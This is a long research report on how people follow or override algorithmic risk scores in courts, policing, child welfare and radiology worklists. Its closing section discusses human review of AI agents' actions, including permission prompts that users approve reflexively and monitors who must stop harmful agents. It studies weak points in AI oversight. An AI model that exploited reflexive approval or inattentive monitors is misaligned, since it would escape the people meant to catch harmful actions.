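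Showing participants the reasons for a score did not remove racial bias either. On average, they still rated black defendants as riskier than the model did and white defendants as less risky, as participants did in every other version.

These participants were ordinary people with a few dollars at stake. They had almost no information about each case that the model lacked, except the defendant's race and sex. A hotline worker who has just spoken to a child's teacher can check a list of reasons against much more information, and might find the list more useful.

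#### When checking is worth the effort

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who sees a plausible list of reasons may assume that somebody has already checked the case.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

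On that view, a reviewer will check a piece of advice when

chance that it is wrong × what the error would cost her > cost of checking

If one recommendation in ten is wrong and each error causes a reviewer 20 minutes of extra work, checking a recommendation saves her time on average only if it takes less than two minutes. An explanation that shortens the check from five minutes to one would therefore lead her to check. She would still skip the check if the explanation were a list of 15 weighted factors that took five minutes to verify, and she might accept the score because the list looks thorough.

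A working paper by Chan found that people may decline an explanation if it would make their decision harder or more uncomfortable, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

### Which information helps with which decision?

Reviewers do seem more likely to follow a score when deciding whether to open a case if they can see the reasons for it. The best field evidence is the 2022 result from Senegal, where seeing warning signs made tax inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly raise the amount recovered. Warning signs can get a reviewer to start a case she would otherwise have put off, perhaps because they show her where to begin.

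A track record should matter most when reviewers decide whether to open a flag, since the decision depends largely on precision. People do respond to track records. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, most students answered alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true.

How people learn a score's track record seems to matter, though. Green and Chen's participants did worse when they saw outcomes one at a time, and Dietvorst and colleagues' volunteers lost confidence in a model after seeing it make errors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes experiments in which some people stopped trusting an AI after a single failure, while being able to interpret the AI had no significant effect on trust. A reviewer who sees individual mistakes may learn that a score is sometimes wrong without learning how often. A summary such as "Of the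 last 200 cases with this score, 31 were real" would be fairer, provided staff examined all 200 and not just the ones that looked suspicious.

Knowledge at Wharton also reports that some people trusted the AI too much. The researchers measured how far each person moved from her first estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

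A person who ignores the AI gets a weight of 0, and one who adopts its estimate gets 1. The article's example of too much trust is someone who starts at 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 50%, and moves past it to 75%, for a weight of 2.

A score's inputs seem more useful than its track record to a reviewer deciding whether to overrule it, because she can see which of the facts she knows are not already included in the score. Workers in the Colorado trial knew roughly what went into the score, and they seem to have benefited from it even though they did not follow it closely. Allegheny's workers wanted the same information but had to infer it from experience. Neither county gave the list of inputs to only some workers, so the case for disclosing inputs rests on what workers said they needed and on the arithmetic of double counting, in which a reviewer adjusts for a fact the score already includes.

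The evidence conflicts most on the effect of showing reasons for individual scores. Showing reasons encouraged tax inspectors to begin audits, made no significant difference to the accuracy of Green and Chen's participants, and led Bansal and colleagues' participants to accept more wrong answers. It helped in the mazes, where a person could check the AI's answer at a glance. A hotline worker can check a reason such as "three previous reports" by opening the file, but she has no quick way to check that three reports should add four points to the score.

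## How do authority, blame and targets shape the decision to override?

Reviewers can overrule a score they trust or follow one they doubt, because the decision has consequences for them as well as for the person being assessed. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 63% of American judges always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% always or often made decisions that matched the recommendations. At least 16% of the judges regularly made decisions that matched the recommendations of a tool they did not regularly agree with. Some may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons, but others probably found it easier or safer to follow the score.

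### Scores that courts adopted and then ignored

Angèle Christin, a communication researcher at Stanford, studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she found that managers liked to describe their organisations as modern and data-driven, but many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores. Some openly questioned the reliability of tools built by for-profit companies, and one former prosecutor told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input".

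These objections concern accuracy, but Christin saw similar behaviour where accuracy was hardly in question. She also observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York, where managers had installed software that counted each article's readers but made no predictions. Some writers avoided it on principle, and one said that looking at the numbers was stressful, but did not complain that they were wrong.

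In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne compare the courts Christin studied with police work Brayne observed in Los Angeles. They report that police and legal professionals resisted predictive tools in the same two ways. Staff dragged their feet, complying slowly and as little as possible, and they obfuscated data, so that what the system recorded or managers saw gave a less clear picture of the work. Brayne and Christin trace the resentment to staff's fears that the tools would take over the skilled part of their jobs and that managers would use them to watch staff more closely.

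Judges have reason to fear that scores will be used to monitor them. Scores let a manager question a judge's decisions without reading the files, because she can list every case in which the judge departed from the recommendation, whether or not the judge had good reasons. Esthappan describes a southern court in Brayne and Christin's research where judges saw the scores as a way of overseeing their discretion and effectively ignored them.

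*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. It argues that individual judges' distrust of the tool cannot explain this. Judges can ignore advice openly because they have a great deal of authority over their own decisions. Police officers and call workers have less authority, and have to think about how an override will look to their superiors.

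### Who takes the blame?

For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers at a mid-sized English police force in 2018. The force had been scoring suspects and convicted offenders since 2016 to decide whom to deal with first. The score multiplies a person's estimated risk of reoffending by the total harm of their recorded offences. For example, a murder adds 100 points to the harm total and a burglary adds 40.

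The officers welcomed the score because they could not keep track of everyone arrested for burglary or robbery. But a chief inspector feared that after a serious incident, somebody would find a high score on the system and the police would be asked, "Why didn't you do it?" At meetings to allocate work, officers had to justify their decisions with reference to the score, especially decisions to ignore it. The chief inspector was comfortable leaving a high-scoring person alone if the score reflected old offences, since the team had at least looked and made a decision.

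All seven officers were keen users of the system, and the manager who was promoting it had introduced them to Marciniak. Their colleagues may have been more willing to ignore the score, or less aware of what it was.

This table shows who is likely to take the blame once the outcome is known. The chief inspector fears the case in the bottom left cell.

| | The score was right | The score was wrong |
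|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer followed it** | Nobody | The reviewer, but she shares it with the people who designed or adopted the tool |
| **The reviewer overruled it** | The reviewer alone | Nobody, and she may get some credit |

Suppose a reviewer cares only about blame. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the score is wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong score and A the blame for overruling a right one. She will overrule the score when

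p × F > (1 − p) × A

which means that p has to exceed A / (A + F). If both kinds of mistake bring 10 units of blame, she overrules any score that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the tool's designers absorb most of the blame for a wrong score, so that F falls to 2, she needs to be 83% sure. She would follow a score that she thought had an 80% chance of being wrong.

If a judge releases a defendant who then attacks someone, the newspaper may report it the next day, but if she jails one who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody will know she made a mistake. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Those in one county had a rule, named after the local paper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it. Esthappan concludes that judges risk public anger when they release someone against a score's advice, but don't suffer politically for being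 harsher than the score.

An official recommendation to release a defendant can reduce the blame a judge faces if the defendant proves dangerous. Suppose jailing a harmless defendant brings 1 unit of blame and releasing a dangerous one brings 10. A judge who cares only about blame will overrule the recommendation if she sees more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) that the defendant is dangerous. If she can halve her blame for a bad release by pointing to the recommendation, the threshold rises to 1 in 6 (about 17%), and she will release more people.

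### What a recommendation changed in Kentucky

Kentucky came close to testing this in June 2011. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The state then began recommending that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone rated low or moderate. The risk calculation didn't change, so if judges had cared only about the algorithm's prediction, the recommendation should have made no difference.

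Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change, and found that lenient bail decisions rose by 50%. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the algorithm gave defendants up to 24 points and counted 14 or more as high risk, so a defendant with 13 points got a lenient recommendation and a very similar one with 14 did not. Other things also differed at that boundary, so Albright subtracted the gap that had existed there before June 2011, and found an increase of around 40% for these borderline cases.

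The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase could have come from the prediction itself. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone had an effect of 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The recommendation also seems to have influenced decisions about defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk without the label, but lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them.

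Albright suggests that the recommendation worked by reducing judges' liability. If a judge releases a defendant as recommended and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Albright called this "reputational cover" in an earlier version of the paper. The results fit that explanation, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may instead have done what the state asked, or taken the recommendation as a sign of how much risk the state would accept.

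Elections provide more direct evidence that scrutiny matters. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before a vote returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards. Their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have risen before the vote and fallen again so soon after it.

The longer-term effects in Kentucky are less impressive. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings are hard to reconcile fully with Albright's figures, although those cover only bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. The difference may be partly because the effect wore off. Esthappan cites an evaluation in which Kentucky judges' use of the scores rose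 sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' support for the tool waned. Following a recommendation presumably protects a judge less from blame once administrators have lost interest in the tool.

### How procedure tilts the choice

An organisation can shift these decisions without touching the score, by choosing which of them a reviewer has to explain. Allegheny's rule that only a supervisor can approve dropping a mandatory case makes one choice slower and more conspicuous than the other. If k is the trouble of getting approval or writing down reasons, a reviewer who cares about both blame and effort will overrule a score when

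p × F > (1 − p) × A + k

Suppose a reviewer expects 10 units of blame for either wrongly accepting a score or wrongly overriding one. If filling in a form to override bothers her as much as 2 units of blame, she will override only when she thinks the score is more than 60% likely to be wrong, up from 50% without the form. She will therefore accept some scores that she thinks are probably wrong.

Requiring people to justify their decisions can also lead them to disregard a score. Marciniak cites research by Waardenburg and colleagues on police analysts who received automated predictions of where crime would happen. Their managers expected them to explain why an area deserved attention, and the analysts largely abandoned the predictions. Unlike officers in the English force, who had to account for ignoring a score, the analysts had to account for acting on one, which is difficult if the software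 gives only a location.

Removing a recommendation can affect decisions as much as adding one. Albright describes a study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people while their immigration cases proceed. Releases fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. But the software's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the removal.

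If an organisation requires reasons only for overrides, its records will also not show how carefully reviewers accepted scores. When a reviewer rejects 40 scores and accepts 400, an auditor can criticise any weak reasons for the 40 rejections, but cannot tell whether she studied the other 400 cases or clicked through them in an afternoon.

### Changing the answers instead of the decision

Staff who have no authority to overrule a tool can sometimes get the result they want by changing what they enter. Saxena and Guha saw this at an American child-welfare agency that used a state-mandated tool for children in foster care. Caseworkers answered 104 questions about a child's needs and strengths. The tool used the answers to determine which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home was suitable, and how much the state would pay the foster parents.

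Caseworkers exaggerated children's problems to raise the payments to foster families. They considered the basic rate too low, and good foster homes were scarce. If a family gave up because it could not afford to continue, the child would have to move again, which tends to be bad for children. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to exaggerate without attracting attention. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores. One supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for their last child and demanded the same for the next.

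The tool's design encouraged this. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months, and if a child had improved, the payment went down. Foster parents who took a child to therapy and helped him settle could earn half as much as those who made no effort.

Other changes had nothing to do with money. When the tool recommended a residential centre that had no room, caseworkers adjusted the answers until it recommended somewhere with space, even if it was not equipped for the child. One member of staff edited a boy's scores before the holidays because the boy became severely ill at that time every year. The tool considered only the past 30 days, so it could not account for this yearly pattern.

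As with the Spanish police questionnaires, the agency's records would not show any of this as overrides. Saxena and Guha report that the answers no longer reflected children's needs, and that some children were sent to services they did not need. Brayne and Christin similarly argue that discretion persists when police and courts use predictive tools, but that the tools move it to parts of the organisation where it is harder to see, and so harder to hold anyone accountable for it.

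How much staff can do this depends on where the data come from. The English police score used offence records, and officers could do little to change it except correct the mistakes they found. For example, one woman appeared on a most-wanted list because police had arrested her along with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, but the arrest had raised her score, and officers took her off the list after reading the file.

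### Targets and crowded calendars

A throughput target sets how many cases a reviewer must finish in a given time, so it favours the quickest response. If accepting a score takes five minutes and overruling it takes 15, because the reviewer has to read the whole file and write down her reasons, she can accept 96 scores in an eight-hour day or overrule 32.

| Daily target | Time needed to accept every score | Most overrides she can fit in |
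|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | 300 minutes | 18 (30%) |
| 80 cases | 400 minutes | 8 (10%) |
| 96 cases | 480 minutes | None |

Raising the target from 60 to 80 cuts the maximum override rate by two-thirds, even if the reviewer's opinion of the scores stays the same. If she thinks 20% of the scores are wrong, she can correct them all under the lower target but only half of them under the higher one.

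Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed described working under time pressure. Their hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and one judge received the reports only as each case was called. Another said he normally looked for the reason behind a high score and decided whether he agreed, but when he had not prepared, he opened the file and went straight to the number. Saxena and Guha likewise warn that any decision tool can become a safe default for staff with heavy caseloads and a lot at stake.

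Targets have the opposite effect when following the score creates more work than ignoring it. The English chief inspector said that working with one high-risk offender could take three to six months, while new names reached the top of the list every couple of weeks. The force had no policy on whether to drop the old names or add the new ones. The inspector relied on gut instinct and tried to manage the top one or two. He could not have followed the full ranking, but he could still be blamed for anyone on it he had not dealt with.

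None of these studies varied a target while holding everything else constant, so they do not show how large the effect is.

### Whom does the resistance protect?

Much of this behaviour looks like self-protection. Esthappan found that judges invoked risk scores when it was politically useful and ignored them otherwise. In one court, most hearings began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. One admitted using the score to justify decisions that a victim opposed. Judges who do this may have no settled opinion on the tool's accuracy.

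But self-protection does not explain every override. One of the judges rejected a recommendation for the strictest release conditions, or electronic monitoring, for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine. His high score came from a long criminal record, which she thought said little about the danger he posed now. She also jailed a man with a low score because he had been carrying a high-capacity gun magazine, which the tool did not take into account. Fear of the newspapers could explain the second decision, but in the first she took a risk she could have avoided by following the score. Both decisions make sense if she was defending her professional judgement, and she had a specific fact to support each.

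Decisions described as professional judgement can also reflect prejudice. Esthappan points out that judges often relied on their own moral views of particular charges, one of the habits risk scores were supposed to reduce. The findings also rest on interviews in which judges described their own decisions, and these do not show whether the defendants they treated as exceptions turned out to be exceptional.

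Some reviewers say they are protecting the people being scored. Marciniak cites studies of probation staff who adjusted the information they entered, partly to prevent what they saw as racial bias in the scores. The foster-care workers who overstated children's needs were often trying to keep a child in a stable home. Resistance can protect people whatever the reviewer's motive. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes judges who systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, which limited some of the tool's potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

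In slides on the Kentucky bail study, Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

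## Does it matter whether the system flags a case or moves it up the queue?

Between September 2017 and March 2019, a hospital in Dallas used software to look for bleeding in brain scans. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) report in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* that warning radiologists about scans made no measurable difference to waiting times until the software also moved those scans up the list.

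At first, a positive result produced a pop-up notice on a side monitor. Later, the software marked the scan in the worklist, the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. In the last phase, marked scans also moved up the list. Neither the pop-ups nor the marks affected how long scans waited (p > 0.99) or how long reports took to produce (p = 0.6). With re-ordering, scans the software classified as positive waited an average of 12.02 minutes, compared with 15.45 minutes for those it classified as negative, after adjustment for how busy the queue was.

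Some reports of the study present this as a before-and-after comparison. Stempniak, in *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*, writes that waits dropped from about 15.75 minutes to 12.01. But O'Neill and colleagues' abstract compares positive scans with negative ones under re-ordering, and gives the average wait for negative scans as 15.45 minutes. The abstract also contains a misprint, because the confidence interval for that average, 15.07 to 15.38, doesn't include it. The upper limit was probably 15.83, which would put 15.45 exactly in the middle.

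The 3.4-minute difference is modest, and the evidence that re-ordering caused it is imperfect. The hospital tried the three methods one after another and did not assign scans to them at random. The radiologists had also had more time to get used to the software by the last phase. The results don't rule out a small benefit from pop-ups or marks.

Still, re-ordering could plausibly work better. O'Neill and colleagues, quoted by Health Imaging, found that waiting made up more than 90% of the turnaround time for the lowest-priority scans and more than 60% for the highest. A pop-up shortens the wait only if a radiologist notices it, abandons her usual order and finds the scan. If the software has already moved the scan, she only has to take the next case.

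### What priority does to a queue

Suppose one radiologist receives five scans an hour, at random times. Her reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. She is busy five-sixths of the time. Because the distribution is exponential, a scan she is already reading will take another 10 minutes on average, however long she has spent on it. A new scan therefore waits an average of r = 5/6 × 10, or about 8.3 minutes, for her to finish her current reading.

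Let q be the share of her time that all scans take up (5/6), and p the share that flagged scans take up. If the software flags one scan in ten, p is 1/12. The average waits are then

first come, first served: r / (1 − q) = 50 minutes

flagged scans, if she always reads them first: r / (1 − p) = 9.1 minutes

other scans, if she reads flagged ones first: r / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 54.5 minutes

The table adds a quieter queue with three scans an hour, and a radiologist who ignores half the flags at random.

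| Average wait in minutes | Flagged, 5 an hour | Others, 5 an hour | Flagged, 3 an hour | Others, 3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged scans first | 9.1 | 54.5 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Half the flags ignored | 30.4 | 52.2 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

In the busy queue, if the reviewer ignores half the flags at random, the flagged scans lose about half their benefit. Those whose flags she follows wait 8.7 minutes, and the others wait 52.2 minutes, like unflagged scans. If half the flags are false alarms and she can tell which, she can ignore only those. Her adherence is still 50%, but every real case that the software flagged now waits 8.7 minutes, slightly less than if she had followed every flag.

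The average wait across all scans is 50 minutes in every row of the busy queue. Re-ordering moves waiting from some patients to others and does not reduce the total, unless the scans that go first are also quicker to read. A comparison of flagged with unflagged scans, like the one in Dallas, therefore overstates the gain a little, because the unflagged scans now wait longer. In the example, flagged scans wait 45.5 minutes less than unflagged scans, but 40.9 minutes less than they would have without re-ordering.

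Most of the remaining 9.1 minutes is spent waiting for the radiologist to finish her current scan. If she set it aside as soon as a flagged one arrived, flagged scans would wait 0.9 minutes and the others 55.5, assuming she could resume without losing any work.

Researchers have extended this calculation. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) allows for several radiologists, software errors, and emergency scans that take precedence over flagged ones. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) adds several diseases and several devices sharing one queue, with and without interruptions. These models estimate how a given reading order would affect waiting times, but radiologists may not follow that order.

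### Why routine scans gain more than emergency ones

Strict priority saves a flagged scan 41 minutes when five scans arrive an hour, but less than five minutes when three do, because scans in the quieter queue already wait much less. Emergency scans also gain little time from it because hospitals already read them first.

Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, measured the delay before a radiologist opened each of 8,723 brain scans at a Chicago hospital. The hospital's software moved positive scans up the list, marked them, and showed them in a flashing widget.

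| Patient | Average delay, unflagged | Average delay, flagged | Median delay, unflagged | Median delay, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 85 minutes | 72 minutes | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Inpatient | 390 minutes | 352 minutes | 298 minutes | 298 minutes |
| Outpatient | 674 minutes | 70 minutes | 326 minutes | 35 minutes |

The difference for emergency scans was not statistically significant. Radiologists opened half of the unflagged emergency scans within 16 minutes anyway, and those working overnight read few other scans. Outpatient scans normally waited behind everything else, so moving one to the front saved hours. But that result is based on only 39 flagged outpatients, and the study has no comparison period without the software.

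The inpatient result is harder to explain, because the median delay was the same with or without a flag even though these scans waited for hours and there was plenty of time to save. The software flagged 41% of inpatient scans, compared with 6% of emergency scans. Many of the flagged inpatients may have been having follow-up scans for a known bleed, which a radiologist would have less reason to hurry.

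Before-and-after results for lung clots follow the same pattern. In a study by Batra and colleagues, summarised by Aidoc, a company that sells triage software, the wait for scans with a clot fell from 33.4 minutes to 21.4 after re-ordering began. During normal working hours, the wait for routine scans fell from 43.7 minutes to 15.3. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that waits for urgent scans did not fall significantly, and that radiologists took as long as before to read each scan.

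The largest reported differences in waiting time come from cases that nobody was treating as urgent. *Advanced machine learning in action* describes software that upgraded 94 of 347 routine brain scans to the highest priority in early 2017. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for those left in the routine queue. By contrast, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study of emergency brain scans in which average turnaround fell only from 75 minutes to 69.

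### When a flag is enough

Later research partly supports the Dallas result on pop-ups. Savage and colleagues tested a pop-up widget for brain bleeds at an Alabama hospital in 2021. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that the study covered 9,954 scans, split into a phase without the software and a phase with it. The widget improved neither accuracy nor speed, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

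A widget may work better if it shows images from the flagged scan. Aidoc's *AI driven triage of intracranial hemorrhage on ED head CT* covers 14,707 emergency scans at a hospital where the widget displayed key images from each flagged scan. Radiologists opened scans with a new bleed after 12.9 minutes on average, false alarms after 16.2 minutes and unflagged scans after 15.7 minutes. They seem to have looked at the images, recognised many of the false alarms and left those scans in the normal reading order. Aidoc has an interest in this result, and radiologists might have reached some of the new bleeds sooner anyway because the patients were visibly ill.

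The clearest exception to the Dallas finding comes from a hospital in Seoul. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) compares the 35 days before the hospital introduced a bleed detector with the 35 days after. The software added a score from 0 to 100 beside each scan on the worklist but did not reorder the list. Two radiologists, who did not know about the study, chose their own reading order.

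With automated triage, the order in which radiologists read the scans became almost unrelated to the order in which the scans were taken. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The radiologists read 76% of bleeds in the first quarter of the day's scans, up from 49%, and the typical bleed moved from about seventh in the day's reading to between first and second.

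Several differences could explain why showing a score in the list worked in Seoul when showing a mark had failed in Dallas. Scans in Seoul took about a day to report on average, so there was far more time to save. The radiologists read only about 12 of these scans a day, few enough to compare at a glance. The score was also very accurate. With a cut-off of 50, the software missed two of 50 bleeds and raised four false alarms, which implies a precision of about 92%, so radiologists had good reason to act on a high score.

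The study's turnaround times are less informative. The average fell from 1,452 minutes to 870 for scans with a bleed, but it also fell from 2,084 to 1,184 for scans without one. Re-ordering alone could not have made both groups so much faster. The hospital had fewer scans in the second period, 415 compared with 541, and something else about the radiologists' work may have changed too. The earlier averages also don't match the reported overall average of 1,610 minutes. With bleeds in 13% of scans, the overall average should be about 2,000 minutes. The researchers relied on the reading order because many other things affect turnaround.

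### When faster reading does not speed up care

In a May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues found that the gains from re-ordering the queue depended on how each hospital organised its work and did not always carry over to others. The largest gain they report is for lung clots found by chance on cancer patients' scans, where the median time to diagnosis fell from 7,714 minutes (more than five days) to 87 minutes. They also say that nobody had reported a randomised trial of re-ordering at several hospitals.

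That was already out of date, because UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the LungIMPACT trial, had announced its results in March 2026. In this randomised trial at five NHS trusts in England, software looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays requested by family doctors, so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones early. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether this led to an earlier CT scan, usually the next step, and earlier diagnosis of any lung cancer.

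When AI moved chest X-rays up the queue, the median time to report one fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not start treatment sooner or have their cancers found at an earlier stage, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) gives a median of 53 days from X-ray to CT both with and without prioritisation. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 53 days, so few patients would have noticed even if their CT had come 13 hours earlier. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes the researchers' conclusion that hospitals should not use worklist prioritisation in this context.

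A brain bleed is different because a doctor can act on the report within minutes. But the brain-scan studies measured when a radiologist opened or reported a scan, and do not show that patients recovered better as a result.

### The price of a fixed order

#### Missed cases wait longer

When the software misses a case, flagged cases move ahead of it. In the busy queue above, a missed bleed waits 54.5 minutes, compared with 50 without the software. The extra wait is small, but it grows with the number of flags. If the software flagged four scans in ten, a missed bleed would wait 75 minutes.

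Triage software can miss many bleeds. The software in *Advanced machine learning in action* caught 70% of the bleeds in the routine queue. It correctly upgraded 60, so it must have left about 26 in the routine queue, where the median wait was more than eight hours. Those scans would have waited for hours without the software too, but with it, 94 other scans went ahead of them, including 34 without a bleed. Ginat's figures from Chicago imply that the software there left more than 200 bleeds unflagged.

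Re-ordering a queue can shorten the average wait for urgent cases while making some of them wait much longer. Baltruschat and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a hospital's X-ray queue and found that re-ordering reduced the average turnaround for critical cases. But the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung rose from 890 minutes to 1,293, presumably because the software sometimes missed one and newer cases kept moving ahead of it. When the researchers capped how long any X-ray could wait, the longest turnaround fell to 979 minutes and most of the improvement in the average remained.

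The American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* warns that reading positive scans first can neglect negative ones that are quick to read and that patients need before they can move on. A patient may be occupying an emergency department bed only because nobody has yet confirmed that her scan is clear.

#### Low-ranked cases may get less attention

A radiologist who knows the software has put the dangerous scans at the top may read the bottom of the list less carefully. In *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely with a bleed detector. A minority reported becoming less vigilant. People may not notice or report their own lapses, so the true share could be higher.

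In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read the same X-rays at least four weeks later in an order set by software. The median time from opening an image to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays the software ranked as normal, but only from 3 minutes to about 1.9 minutes for those it ranked as critical.

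Twelve seconds may be enough for a clear X-ray when the report is nearly written already. The software also drafted the reports in the second session, which probably accounts for much of the time saved, and the radiologists had seen the images before. They removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases but added a finding it had missed in only 3.1%. Either the software missed very little, or the radiologists were better at rejecting its findings than at noticing its omissions. The study did not check the reports against an independent diagnosis, so it cannot show which.

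The Seoul radiologists correctly diagnosed both bleeds that their software missed. Two cases are too few to be reassuring, and the radiologists were experienced specialists who rarely made mistakes before the software was introduced. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would have to show radiologists the same scan near the top of the list and near the bottom, with no other information from the software. Random checks of low-ranked cases could at least show how many problems reviewers miss there.

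#### Reviewers know things the ranking does not include

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a commentary on the Dallas study, Bhalla and O'Connor (2021) point out that the study covered only one kind of scan, during normal working hours. Most worklists are more varied. Bhalla and O'Connor ask whether a brain scan with one urgent finding should go ahead of a chest X-ray with two, and what should happen if a bleed has grown since yesterday. A detector that reports only whether blood is present doesn't provide enough information to answer either question, but a radiologist who knows the patient can often answer them.

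Ginat mentions that radiologists may look at the widget's images, decide that a flagged bleed is small or that the flag is a false alarm, and leave the case for later. They couldn't do this if the order of the queue were strictly enforced. At the hospital in Aidoc's study, a strict order would have sent 243 false alarms to the front of the queue, although radiologists there could apparently recognise many of them.

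Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists who rearrange their own queues tend to work more slowly. None of the worklist studies compares an enforced order with one that radiologists could change, so they don't measure the value of radiologists' local knowledge.

Some of that knowledge could go into the ranking. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* describes a mathematical model that ranks patients by the expected harm of making them wait, without first diagnosing them. The model also accounts for how busy the emergency department is. The usual method, which diagnoses patients first and then ranks them, matched it only when the software's diagnoses were always correct.

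## Do the same patterns appear when people review the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent may keep working while a person decides whether to stop it, whereas a scan stays the same while it waits for a radiologist. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent works in a loop, in which it plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans again. Any step could do harm, and few people have time to read them all, so software often selects which ones a person reviews.

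Sometimes the reviewer is the agent's own user. The agent asks her for permission to run a command and doesn't run it until she answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls such a pause a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. The user knows what she asked for, but every question interrupts her work.

The worst mistake a user can make when reviewing an agent's actions is to approve a harmful one. A staff member who monitors agents instead receives an alert about something an agent has already done, perhaps on a task she knows nothing about. She has to work out what it means while the agent may still be running, and her worst mistake is failing to stop a harmful agent.

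### What a 97% approval rate can show

The best public figures on permission requests are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks the higher figure suggests that many users approve requests reflexively.

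A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who reads them all and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any has a lower approval rate, 97%, but will usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

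Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions by customer-built agents appeared irreversible, although one of Anthropic's own models made that judgement. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which shows that they are willing to disagree with it. But a plan gives them more to disagree about, so the gap between 39% and 3% need not reflect a difference in attention.

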